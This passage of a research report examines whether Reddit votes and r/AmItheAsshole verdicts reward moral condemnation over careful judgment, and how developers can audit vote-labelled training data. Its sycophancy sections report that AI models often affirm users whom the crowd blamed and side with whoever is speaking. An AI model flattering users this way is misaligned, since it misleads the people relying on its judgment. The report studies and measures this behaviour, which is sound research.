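Videos that expressed condemnation had more views, likes and comments in both countries. Park and colleagues conclude that outrage leads people to take part as well as to watch. But in the American data, these videos had 128% more likes and only about 18% more likes per view, so most of their lead in likes came from larger audiences.

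Praising videos had smaller audiences than condemning videos, but their viewers seem to have been more willing to click "like". A developer who ranks these videos by total likes would favor condemnation, but ranking by likes per view might favor praise.

Comments per view rose by about 57% in the United States and 66% in Korea, more than likes did. Some of those comments may have been objections, and Park and colleagues had no count of dislikes.

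Some of these differences could come from the videos' topics, which the analysis did not adjust for. Condemning titles were most common in coverage of political scandals, trials and murders, which draw attention however a channel words its titles. The labels were also less reliable in English, where human annotators agreed only moderately (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.75 in Korean).

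### What people engage with and what they want

An engagement count may rise because people react to something they would prefer not to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed and the first ten tweets from Twitter's ranked feed, which selects tweets by predicted engagement, such as retweets, replies and time spent looking.

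Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. They judged what emotions each tweet's author expressed, whether they wanted to see similar tweets, and, for political tweets, whether the tweet attacked the other side.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest-first feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
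| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the newest-first feed. Predicted engagement was therefore a poor guide to what people wanted to see about politics, the subject where moral language is most common. Both feeds reflect the user's own choice of accounts to some extent, so that choice alone doesn't explain the extra anger in the ranked feed.

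Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the same 20 or so. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People apparently don't mind condemnation when it targets their opponents, so asking for their considered preferences would not necessarily produce fair judgments.

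The audit compares whole feeds, so it can't show which kind of engagement caused the difference. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked at each kind separately in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They asked American users of X how much they cared about values such as tradition and caring for others. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, and measured how closely the posts each person engaged with matched that person's stated values. A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and a negative score means the posts expressed the opposite of the person's values.

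| Engagement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply in order to confront someone. The sample was small, with 961 engagements from 149 people, and only 6.8% of the engagements were replies.

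An upvote is probably more like a "like" than a reply, which is somewhat reassuring for datasets built from votes. But the totals shown on posts matched users' values less closely than the users' own likes and reposts did. Developers normally download these totals, which combine the reactions of everyone who saw the post.

### How far the findings carry over to Reddit scores

Sharing spreads a message to new people, who can share it again, so a small preference can look large in the share count. Suppose a tweet, and each retweet of it, leads on average to 0.5 further retweets. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which adds up to 1. If a moral word raises the average by 9%, to 0.545, the expected total rises by 20%. An upvote can also bring a comment more readers by moving it up the page, but only from among the people who visit that thread.

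Downvotes make a larger difference. Suppose 5% of readers upvote a careful reply and 1% downvote it, while 6% upvote a condemning reply and 2.5% downvote it. Per 100 readers, the condemning reply scores higher on a site with only likes, by 6 to 5, but the careful reply scores higher on Reddit, by 4 to 3.5. In a community where almost everyone agreed with the condemning reply and only 1% downvoted it, its score would rise to 5, putting it ahead again. These rates are invented, but the Twitter finding that moral-emotional language works best among political allies suggests that a subreddit's makeup matters.

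Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) provide the closest direct evidence in *The Language of Approval*. They analyzed 11 million Reddit posts from 100 subreddits and estimated how features of the writing changed the odds of a high score, adjusting for the author's reputation and activity, the time of posting and the community. The estimates show cause and effect only if no other factor influenced both the writing and the votes.

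Toxic language lowered the odds of a high score slightly, by about 5%. If 10% of otherwise similar posts get a high score, toxic language would reduce that share to about 9.5%. Clear, readable writing raised the odds much more, by about 40% for each standard deviation, which would take the same 10% to about 13.5%. Language that explained causes also raised the odds.

However, tentative, hedged language, another sign of careful judgment, lowered a post's odds of a high score in the study by Goyal and colleagues. If voters treat comments the same way, the careful reply about the brother's rent might gain votes for its reasons but lose some for saying "I'd want to know why he missed the last repayment". Voters may judge hedging differently in an answer, though, because many of the posts studied start a discussion or ask for help.

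Toxicity is also a poor measure of moral performance. "Anyone with a shred of decency would have paid" is a harsh moral judgment, but it contains no insults or swear words, so a toxicity model might give it a low score. The same model would give a high score to a threat with no moral content.

Other studies disagree about how votes relate to harsh language. In the audit of Reddit Answers, more toxic comments scored very slightly higher than others in the same thread. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) analyzed 110 million messages from Parler, a social network popular with the American right. It found no association between upvotes and toxicity for posts, but for comments, users who received more upvotes tended to be more toxic. The same user's upvotes and toxicity also rose and fell together over weeks and months, but not over longer periods.

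Differences between communities may explain some of the disagreement. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) cites research which found that the 1,000 most upvoted comments of 2017 on r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump subreddit, contained much more extreme and hateful speech than comments with fewer upvotes. Subreddits with strict standards can have a milder form of this problem. Moderators of r/AskHistorians told interviewers that visitors mostly upvote appealing comments that fit their biases, while more accurate comments get fewer upvotes.

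Results for low scores don't necessarily apply to high ones either. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (2024) counted a Reddit comment as downvoted if its score was zero or less. Its results barely changed with stricter cutoffs down to −10, but positive cutoffs gave different results. So Dolma's reason for removing low-scoring comments doesn't show what kinds of comments get the highest scores.

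The Twitter findings are a good reason to check Reddit data for the same tendency, but they are only weak evidence that it exists there. The Reddit evidence so far shows small and inconsistent effects for harsh language, and no study covered here tested whether moral-emotional language is related to net votes on comments.

### From moral language to moral performance

Even a firm finding that voters reward moral language would not show that they prefer performance to judgment, because the word lists don't distinguish the two. One example tweet from Brady and colleagues says that fighting climate change is fighting hunger and asks for a fair climate deal. Burton and colleagues mention "compassion" as a moral-emotional word. A thoughtful reply urging compassion for the brother would therefore count as moral-emotional, while a sneering reply with no listed words would not.

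The comparison group matters too. Tweets with few moral-emotional words include jokes, links and routine announcements as well as careful arguments. An outraged tweet may spread further than an announcement but not further than a balanced argument on the same subject. A Reddit thread about a moral dispute contains few announcements, so most comments compete with other moral judgments.

Popular condemnation can also be right. Suppose the man had borrowed the $2,000 from his brother, promised to repay it before the rent was due, and spent it on a vacation. "That is disgraceful" would then be reasonable, and readers who upvoted it might have considered the facts carefully. A developer who removed every comment with such language would lose sound judgments along with empty ones, and might teach a model to be evasive about serious wrongdoing.

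*Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) points out that Reddit votes do not explicitly express a moral view. A reader who upvotes a denunciation may agree with its verdict, enjoy its wording or want more people to see it.

There is also evidence that careful replies can earn votes. When Jaech and colleagues predicted the karma of Reddit comments, measures of a comment's informativeness and relevance improved the predictions in more communities than any other kind of language feature. Informative comments are not always fair, and the study did not focus on moral disputes. Still, a reply that mentions the unpaid loan and suggests paying the landlord directly has qualities that Reddit voters often reward.

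None of these studies compares replies that answer the same question, reach the same verdict and have similar exposure, but differ in how they treat the facts and the other side. That comparison would be needed to show that voters favor moral performance over judgment. The claim is plausible, especially in communities where most people agree, but it remains unproven.

### How much selection adds

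If voters have such a preference, its effect depends on how strictly a developer selects. The following numbers are invented to show how this works.

Suppose 10% of comments are moral performance, and each comment has a latent score, an underlying number that determines its rank. For the other 90%, latent scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for moral performance have the same spread but a mean of 0.2. The developer keeps every comment above some cutoff. If a share *p* of the performances and a share *q* of the other comments pass, then:

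share of performance among kept comments = 0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 0.9*q*)

With a cutoff of 0, 57.9% of the performances and half of the other comments pass, so performance makes up 0.0579 / (0.0579 + 0.45) = 11.4% of what the developer keeps. The table repeats the calculation for other cutoffs, and for cases in which voters dislike performance (a lead of −0.2) or favor it more strongly (a lead of 0.5).

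| Other comments that pass | Performance kept, lead of −0.2 | Performance kept, lead of 0.2 | Performance kept, lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.6% | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 13.4% | 19.4% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 15.7% | 27.4% |

A small lead has more effect at a high cutoff than at a low one, because most comments of both kinds pass a low cutoff. With a lead of 0.2, performances are 1.16 times as likely as other comments to pass a cutoff that half of the others pass, and 1.67 times as likely to pass one that only 1% of the others pass. Raising the cutoff amplifies whatever voters prefer, so it works against performance if voters dislike it.

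Dolma's minimum score of 3 is closer to the lenient end. By the 2015 figures, fewer than 45% of Reddit comments would pass it. Choosing only the top answer in a thread, as the DataComp-LM team did for its examples from ExplainLikeImFive, is stricter. If a thread has one moral performance and nine other comments, a lead of 0.2 gives the performance a 13.4% chance of ranking first, compared with 10% if voters had no preference.

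Exposure and luck usually weaken the effect. Suppose the lead of 0.2 applies only to a comment's appeal to voters, and appeal accounts for half of the variance in final scores. The lead in final scores shrinks to 0.14 standard deviations, and if the cutoff is set so that 1% of the other comments pass, performances make up 13.8% of the comments that pass instead of 15.7%. But if performances also get more exposure, for example because people write them faster and post them earlier, their lead in final scores could be larger than appeal alone would produce.

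Preference training can widen the lead further, as in the earlier example of condemning comments. With a lead of 0.2, a moral performance outscores a randomly chosen comment of another kind 55.6% of the time. If a reward model learns only this difference, the share of the language model's answers that are moral performances rises from 10% to 12% with β at 1, and to 52% with β at 0.1. A real reward model also learns about relevance, clarity and other qualities, which could weaken or strengthen this effect.

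## Crowd verdicts on moral disputes as training labels

On most of Reddit, scores are the only user judgments that dataset builders can download. Users of r/AmItheAsshole, a subreddit for personal disputes, also state who they think was in the wrong. Researchers have trained models to predict these verdicts and, more recently, have used the verdicts to test whether chatbots side with their users too readily.

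### How the community reaches a verdict

A post tells the story of a conflict from the poster's side and asks whether the poster behaved badly. The stories collected for *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* averaged 381 words. Readers hear only one account, so they judge the story as told. If the man who refused to pay his brother's rent left out that his brother had once paid rent for him, almost all readers might clear him.

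Each direct reply must give a code and explain it. The shares below come from *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), a dataset built from the subreddit.

| Code | Stands for | Who was wrong | Share of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party | 54.4% |
| YTA | You're the asshole | The poster | 29.8% |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody | 8.9% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everyone | 4.8% |
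| INFO | More information needed | Undecided | 2.1% |

Published accounts differ on how these replies become an official verdict. According to *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, the community accepts the code in the highest-rated comment. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) describes an 18-hour wait, after which a program adds up the upvotes on all comments with each code. A researcher can also ignore upvotes and count how many commenters chose each code. In an invented thread about the brother's rent, the three methods give three different verdicts:

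| Code | Comments | Upvotes on the top comment | Upvotes on all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | 2 | **900** | 950 |
| NTA | 5 | 400 | **1,100** |
| NAH | **8** | 60 | 200 |

The top-comment rule depends most on luck, because a single comment that was early or funny can decide the label. Adding up the upvotes for each verdict reduces that risk but still favors verdicts whose comments more people saw. Counting comments gives every commenter equal weight but leaves out everyone who voted without writing. Commenters can read earlier replies before writing their own, so herding may affect all three methods.

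### Scruples, ETHICS and Delphi

Lourie and colleagues counted comments on 32,766 stories posted between November 2018 and April 2019, which gave them 626,714 judgments. They used only direct replies to make the judgments more relevant and independent. Because posters sometimes edit their stories after reading the replies, they recovered the original text from a copy that a bot saves in the comments.

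Scruples keeps stories that divided the community and records the share of commenters who gave each verdict. These shares are often imprecise, since the median story has only eight judgments. If five of eight commenters say NTA, the recorded share is 63%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 86%. Lourie and colleagues estimated that even a classifier given the community's true split on each story would score only 0.71 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

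A model trained on such data should distinguish its own uncertainty from disagreement among people. A prediction of 50% could mean that the community is evenly split, or that it is nearly unanimous but the model can't predict which verdict it favors. To separate these cases, Lourie and colleagues had the model output a positive number, α, for each verdict. The predicted share for a verdict is its α divided by the sum of all the α values. For two verdicts, values of 50 and 50 confidently predict an even split. Values of 0.1 and 0.1 also give 50%, but they mean that nearly everyone probably agrees on one verdict or the other.

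Models trained on the full set of judgments usually predicted how the community divided slightly better than models trained on the majority verdict alone. The exception was a method that treated every comment as a separate training example, which let stories with thousands of comments dominate. A developer can avoid this by giving each story equal weight.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, wanted clear cases for their ETHICS dataset because it tests whether models know basic moral concepts. It has more than 130,000 examples, of which about 11,000 are long stories from a subreddit where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The team kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of voters agreed. They also removed highly political or sexual stories.

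Delphi, a model that makes moral judgments about everyday situations, is less directly connected to votes. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) reports that Delphi's training set combines ETHICS with three other collections and that the material comes from online forums such as Reddit. But stories taken from Reddit can be labeled by paid workers. Only about 8% of the examples in ETHICS have labels based on Reddit votes, and paid workers wrote most of the rest. Delphi's use of ETHICS therefore doesn't show that votes had much influence on its judgments.

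### What an agreement cutoff removes

A 95% cutoff is stricter than it may sound. Suppose exactly 100 people vote on each story, independently of one another. The table shows how often a story passes at different levels of agreement in the wider community.

| Community members who agree | Chance that the story passes |
|---|---|
| 99% | More than 99% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 80% | Less than 0.01% |

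A story on which nine out of ten people agree would usually be filtered out. The dispute over the brother's rent, with an unpaid loan on one side and a possible eviction on the other, almost certainly would be. In most of the stories that remain, the answer is obvious from the text, so a model can do well by recognizing plain wrongdoing without learning to weigh competing considerations.

The minimum of 100 votes removes stories that few people saw or answered. If each comment with a code counted as one vote, this rule alone would remove more than half of the stories in Scruples.

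Hendrycks and colleagues recognized that a system should detect when people disagree. They built a separate set of about 1,000 stories that had split the voters, and tested whether three models were less certain about these than about clear cases. Given one story of each kind, the best model was less certain about the contentious one 69% of the time, and the other two 58% and 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. These are small models released in 2018 and 2019, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a model trained on clear cases may not learn to recognize a contentious one.

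If the developer lowers the cutoff but keeps only the majority verdict, a 51–49 split gets the same label as a 99–1 split, which teaches the model to be equally sure of both. Recording each verdict's share of the vote, as in Scruples, avoids this. Neither approach detects facts that the poster left out, and a misleading story can produce near-perfect agreement.

### Sympathy for the poster, outrage at the other party

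For *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Botzer, Gu and Weninger used the codes to study moral judgment in communities that don't have them. They worked in three steps:

1. They took about 1.26 million coded comments from r/AmItheAsshole, on posts with at least 50 comments each. They called NTA and NAH positive, and YTA and ESH negative.
2. They trained a classifier to predict from a comment's text whether its judgment of the poster was positive or negative. It was right 89% of the time.
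3. They applied it to the highest-scoring direct reply to each post in ten other subreddits, including r/relationship_advice and r/confessions. The result became the post's "moral valence".

Posts with positive valence scored significantly higher than posts with negative valence. This seems to conflict with the Twitter studies in which negative moral language often spread further. Botzer and colleagues suggest that personal stories differ from news headlines, which set political groups against each other.

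Botzer and colleagues also read some of the posts and replies. Many posters who were judged positively had been wronged by someone else, and the replies often combined sympathy for the poster with outrage at the other person. A reply with a positive valence can therefore harshly condemn someone other than the poster. The researchers did not count how often this happened. If it is common, a reward model trained on such replies could learn to comfort the person asking and denounce the other person in the dispute.

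The link between valence and score doesn't show that voters prefer such replies, because the scores belong to the posts and the study did not compare sympathetic, outraged and careful replies to the same post. Botzer and colleagues also could not verify that the classifier worked outside r/AmItheAsshole. Some positively judged posts, mostly in r/CasualConversation, contained no moral question.

Botzer and colleagues argue that positive valence causes higher scores, because a post's text exists before anyone votes on it. But they measured valence from a reply, which appears after the post and competes for votes while the post is still collecting its own. A post that becomes popular may attract different readers, who favor a different reply. A story's subject could also affect both its score and how people respond.

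### Using the crowd to test for sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. Researchers can check answers to factual questions against the facts. Personal disputes have no established correct answers, so a Stanford group led by Myra Cheng used verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole instead.

In *Social Sycophancy* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues gave eight models 2,000 posts in which the top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 in which it cleared the poster. The models had to answer YTA or NTA.

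| Model | Cleared a poster the community blamed | Blamed a poster the community cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout, asked for direct advice even if critical | 8% | 77% |
| Average of eight models, without that request | 44% | 25% |

Both columns matter, because a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect 0% in the first. Asking Llama 4 Scout for critical advice moved it a long way toward blaming everyone. A developer who tested only on posters the community had blamed would see a large improvement, but would not see that the model also blamed more of the other posters.

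In a later paper by the group, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts in which the community had blamed the poster. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The human figure for comparison is 0% because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict.

The main argument for using the crowd's verdict is that it doesn't depend on what the asker wants to hear. In the same paper, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people, who either imagined themselves in a dispute or discussed a real one of their own. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Labels from the people asking would therefore tend to reward agreement. Reddit's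 bystanders have less reason to want the poster cleared, though they have their own biases.

### Is the crowd too harsh?

If the crowd condemns people unfairly, a chatbot that disagrees with it may be giving better advice. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. In their 2025 paper, Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the subreddit finds posters not at fault disproportionately often, but they also note that critics find Reddit users too harsh.

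Even a fairly accurate crowd can be wrong about many of the posters it blames. Suppose 30% of posters are really at fault, and the top comment is right 90% of the time whether or not the poster is at fault. Out of 1,000 posts, the top comments correctly blame 270 people and wrongly blame 70. About 21% of the YTA verdicts are then wrong, compared with 5% of the NTA verdicts. A perfectly fair judge would affirm 21% of the blamed posters and look somewhat sycophantic. For crowd error to explain the whole 51%, the top comment would have to be wrong about 31% of the time. That would be a high error rate, but these numbers are invented and nobody has measured the real error rate.

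The errors may also affect some groups of posters more than others. In r/relationships, the classifier in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* found negative judgments for 35% of posts by men and 27% of posts by women. Men may have described worse behavior, or commenters may have judged them more strictly. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) proposes that commenters show more understanding to posters of their own gender or a similar age. A model trained on the verdicts could learn any such bias as if it were a moral rule.

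*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that relies less on the crowd being right. It pairs 1,591 posts whose writers the community had judged not at fault (NTA) with GPT-4o rewrites from the other party's point of view. A model that answers NTA to both versions is siding with whoever is speaking. On average, the 11 models did this in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

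This is stronger evidence of sycophancy than disagreement with the crowd, because a model with unusual but consistent values should still blame only one side. But the models could answer only YTA or NTA, so a model that thought nobody was at fault had to say NTA twice. The rewriting also introduced errors. In a five-week course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (2026), Alexis Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only faithful rewrites lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

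Results also depend on which kind of sycophancy a test measures. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that ELEPHANT ranked Gemini least sycophantic, while SycEval, which mainly tests agreement with factual claims, ranked it most sycophantic.

### The right verdict in the wrong tone

ELEPHANT also compares the style of models' answers with that of the top human comments. On posts where the community blamed the poster, models offered emotional validation 50 percentage points more often than the top comments did, and gave indirect answers 57 points more often. ELEPHANT thus uses the top comment as a standard for how to reply, as well as a source of the verdict.

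Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, argue that such measures penalize a good way of disagreeing. A receptive reply acknowledges the other person's view, hedges its claims and looks for common ground, but can still conclude that the person was wrong. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite top comments from ELEPHANT's posts to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of the rewrites, but the rewrites got much higher sycophancy scores.

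The researchers then showed 200 people pairs of replies with the same verdict. People rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and even participants who thought the poster was in the wrong preferred receptive replies overall. Evidently, the top-voted comments were far from the best way to deliver their verdicts.

Receptiveness may not explain all of that gain, because a language model had rewritten the prose. When models rewrote their own replies, receptiveness rose almost as much, but ratings rose by only 0.13 points. Ratings of the human comments may have risen partly because the writing improved, or the models' original replies may already have been receptive enough.

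This gives dataset builders a reason to separate the verdict from the comment containing it. Using "YTA" as a label teaches a model whom the community blamed, while using the top comment as the preferred response also teaches it the comment's tone. Isley and colleagues found that models could be both independent and receptive if they formed their own judgment before writing the reply.

Researchers have rarely tested either the verdict or the tone against expert judgment. These papers mostly compare one crowd with another. Cheng and colleagues report that their *Science* results hold when paid online workers supply the baseline, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that annotators in India matched 93.9% of the labels on the everyday-morality part of ETHICS. Agreement between crowds makes it less likely that a verdict is peculiar to Reddit, but it can't show what mediators, ethicists or a panel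 that had heard both sides would decide, especially in the divided cases that ETHICS leaves out.

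## Checking what a vote-labeled dataset rewards

Anyone with a set of vote-labeled pairs can test whether the labels favor moral performance. The audit below starts with the labels and ends with a reward model trained on them:

1. List observable signs of moral performance and of careful judgment.
2. For each pair, record which reply shows each sign more, and have people check a sample of these annotations.
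3. Compare only replies to the same post, and account for length and posting time.
4. Estimate how much each sign changes a reply's chance of winning.
5. Rewrite replies so that only one sign changes, and score both versions with the reward model.

### Defining and annotating the signs

Each sign has to be something annotators can find in the text. These suggestions use the dispute over the brother's rent:

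| Question for the annotator | Example | Sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply attacks a person's character more? | "Anyone with a shred of decency would have paid" | Moral performance |
| Which reply states its verdict with fewer qualifications? | "That is disgraceful" | Moral performance |
| Which reply mentions a fact that counts against its own verdict? | "He didn't repay you last time", in a reply that urges helping him | Careful judgment |
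| Which reply does more to explain the other person's situation? | "Losing his home would hurt him far more" | Careful judgment |
| Which reply names something it would need to know? | "I'd want to know why he missed the last repayment" | Careful judgment |

Annotators should also record each reply's verdict so that the auditor can compare replies with the same verdict. Otherwise, a preference for blaming the man who refused could look like a preference for harsh language.

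A language model can do most of the annotation. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, ask one to pick the response that shows a trait more, or to answer "both" or "neither". They point out that this is often easier than giving every response a consistent score. They then summarize how far people's choices favor the trait:

strength = kappa × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picks one response as showing more of a trait. Kappa measures how often that response wins, compared with chance, and here equals (win rate − 0.5) / 0.5. Strength is relevance times kappa. If one reply is more condemning in 10% of pairs and wins 60% of those, kappa is 0.2 and strength is 0.02. Strength is also 0.02 for a trait that differs in every pair if the response showing more of it wins only 51% of the time. Moral condemnation is rare in most datasets,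 so an auditor should report its win rate and relevance separately.

At least two people should then label a random sample of pairs without seeing the scores, because a language model may mistake any blunt reply for an attack on character. But the labelers may judge a reply more careful because they agree with it, so the auditor should also ask for their own verdicts and check whether their labels depend on those verdicts.

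### Comparing replies to the same post

A shocking story can attract both harsh replies and a large audience, which makes harshness look popular. Pairing replies to the same post avoids this. Goyal and colleagues made similar comparisons within threads in their audit of Reddit Answers.

Voters may prefer longer replies regardless of content, which is a reason to adjust for word count. But explaining the other side takes words, so the adjustment can also remove some of the measured benefit of careful judgment. The auditor should report the results with and without the adjustment.

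Posting time can make voters appear to prefer one type of reply when they don't in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which keeps only pairs that the later reply won. Suppose voters like anecdotes and practical advice equally, but people tend to post anecdotes later. If the anecdote is the later reply in 55% of pairs that contain one of each, it will win 55% of those that SHP keeps. Adding the time difference to a regression can't fix this, because the time difference alone would predict every label.

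The auditor has to go back to the full threads and include the pairs that SHP drops, then compare how often a later anecdote outscores earlier advice with how often later advice outscores an earlier anecdote. If voters favor neither kind of comment and the delays are similar, the two rates should be about equal.

Adjusting for a comment's position on the page can remove part of the effect of its wording. A forceful opening, for example, may win early votes, which move the comment up and bring it more readers. Goyal and colleagues therefore estimated each association with and without the adjustment. They found that score, position and timing accounted for 51% of the association between a comment's formal language and its selection by Reddit Answers.

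### How many pairs an audit needs

Small preferences take a lot of data to detect. If a reply with some sign really wins a share *p* of the time, the number of independent pairs needed to distinguish this from 50% is about:

*n* = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%, meaning four out of five such audits would detect the preference. For a win rate of 53%, the formula gives (1.40 / 0.03)², or about 2,180 pairs.

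| True win rate | Pairs that differ on the sign | Total pairs if 10% differ |
|---|---|---|
| 51.5% | 8,720 | 87,200 |
| 53% | 2,180 | 21,800 |
| 55% | 780 | 7,800 |
| 60% | 190 | 1,900 |

The total includes only pairs in which one reply shows the sign more than the other. If both replies condemn the man equally, comparing their scores can't show whether voters favor condemnation.

Three common problems raise the requirement for detecting a 53% win rate:

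- **Related pairs:** Pairs from one thread share readers and often share comments. With five pairs per post and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the auditor needs 1.8 times as many, or about 3,920.
- **Annotation errors:** If the annotator picks the wrong reply 10% of the time, a true win rate of 53% looks like 52.4%, and the audit needs about 3,400 pairs.
- **Many signs:** Testing ten signs gives chance ten opportunities to produce a false result. A stricter significance level of 0.5% corrects for this but takes about 3,700 pairs.

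### Finding features without choosing them first

A list of signs can only cover what the auditor thought to look for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-step method that searches a dataset for recurring differences between responses.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The team computes a 1,536-number embedding for each response, then subtracts response B's from response A's to represent how the two responses differ.

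**Break the difference into features.** A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few building blocks. Here it learns 32 directions, *d*₁ to *d*₃₂, and approximates each difference as:

embedding(A) − embedding(B) ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*₃₂*d*₃₂

Training makes the approximation as close as possible while allowing only about four of the *z* values per pair to be nonzero. A positive value means response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does. Training does not use the votes at this stage.

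To describe each feature in words, a language model reads five pairs with high values of the feature and describes how the responses differ. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the team keeps it only if the answers correlate with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 descriptions passed. The correlations averaged 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match, so a description is only a rough guide to what its feature measures.

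**Relate each feature to winning.** The last step is a logistic regression:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(α + β*z* + γ × difference in word count)

A positive β means that responses with more of the feature tend to win, after adjusting for length. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate by comparing pairs in which A has more of the feature with pairs in which B does. A change of +10 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 55% of the time and the other wins about 45%.

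Movva and colleagues caution that these correlations may not show what caused people's choices. A reward model can learn such a pattern whether or not it influenced those choices.

### What won on Reddit

For Reddit, Movva and colleagues used pairs from SHP-2 with clear differences in score. They left out questions with objectively correct answers and took at most 1,000 pairs from each subreddit. (Their appendix describes the opposite filter, removing pairs marked as subjective. This is probably a slip, but anyone repeating the analysis should check the code.)

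| What the reply does | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Gives a long explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | 20% |
| Shares anecdotes or encouragement in place of practical steps | +10 | 18% |
| Answers definitively, with no caveats | +8 | 12% |
| Uses slang or other informal wording | +7 | 10% |
| Gives general advice without personal anecdotes | +7 | 23% |
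| Jokes instead of giving detailed guidance | +3 | 11% |
| Gives cautionary, corrective advice | 0 | 11% |
| Gives a brief reply with little substance | −12 | 8% |

The preference for unqualified answers is the most relevant to moral performance. *The Language of Approval* by Goyal and colleagues similarly found that hedged posts were less likely to score highly. But this result doesn't show that voters reward overconfidence about right and wrong, because a definitive answer may be correct when someone asks how long to boil an egg.

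Some findings appear to contradict each other. Concise advice and long explanations both won, as did anecdotes and advice without anecdotes. The short descriptions probably leave out what distinguishes these features. Movva and colleagues recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values before drawing conclusions.

The preference for jokes is weak. Only 12 of the 25 Reddit features clearly predicted the winner, and 12 had effects of at least 6 points, so jokes are probably not among them. However, in a separate comparison where a language model labeled 10,000 pairs from each dataset, flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit.

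The results for anecdotes and informality also conflict with Goyal and colleagues' audit of Reddit Answers, where formal comments scored higher and comments based on personal experience scored lower. The two studies covered different communities, and the audit included replies to other comments. Posting time could also explain some of the conflict. If SHP-2 uses the same timestamp rule as SHP, the winner is always the later reply, and Movva and colleagues adjusted only for length, not posting time. In the example above, anecdotes won 55% of pairs even though voters had no preference, and that result would appear in the table as +10.

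Other groups of judges differ from Reddit voters on some features and agree with them on others. Annotators for PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations about contested topics such as abortion and religion, favored neutral, nonpartisan language by 9 points and disliked definitive opinions by 8. But like Reddit voters, visitors to Chatbot Arena preferred more confident answers (a strength of 0.10), according to Findeis and colleagues, who also found that these visitors slightly disliked answers that admitted uncertainty (−0.05).

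Expertise may weaken such preferences. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several kinds of judges rated the same pairs of answers, the preference for wordier answers was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among other people and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. A developer could have experts on moral disputes judge a sample of the Reddit pairs and check whether they favor unqualified verdicts less than the voters did.

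### Honest criticism or moral performance?

Movva and colleagues also compared 12 broader features across datasets. Reddit users preferred critical replies that emphasized harms and negative consequences, but annotators for Community Alignment disliked them. Those annotators chose among answers that a model had written to reflect different values.

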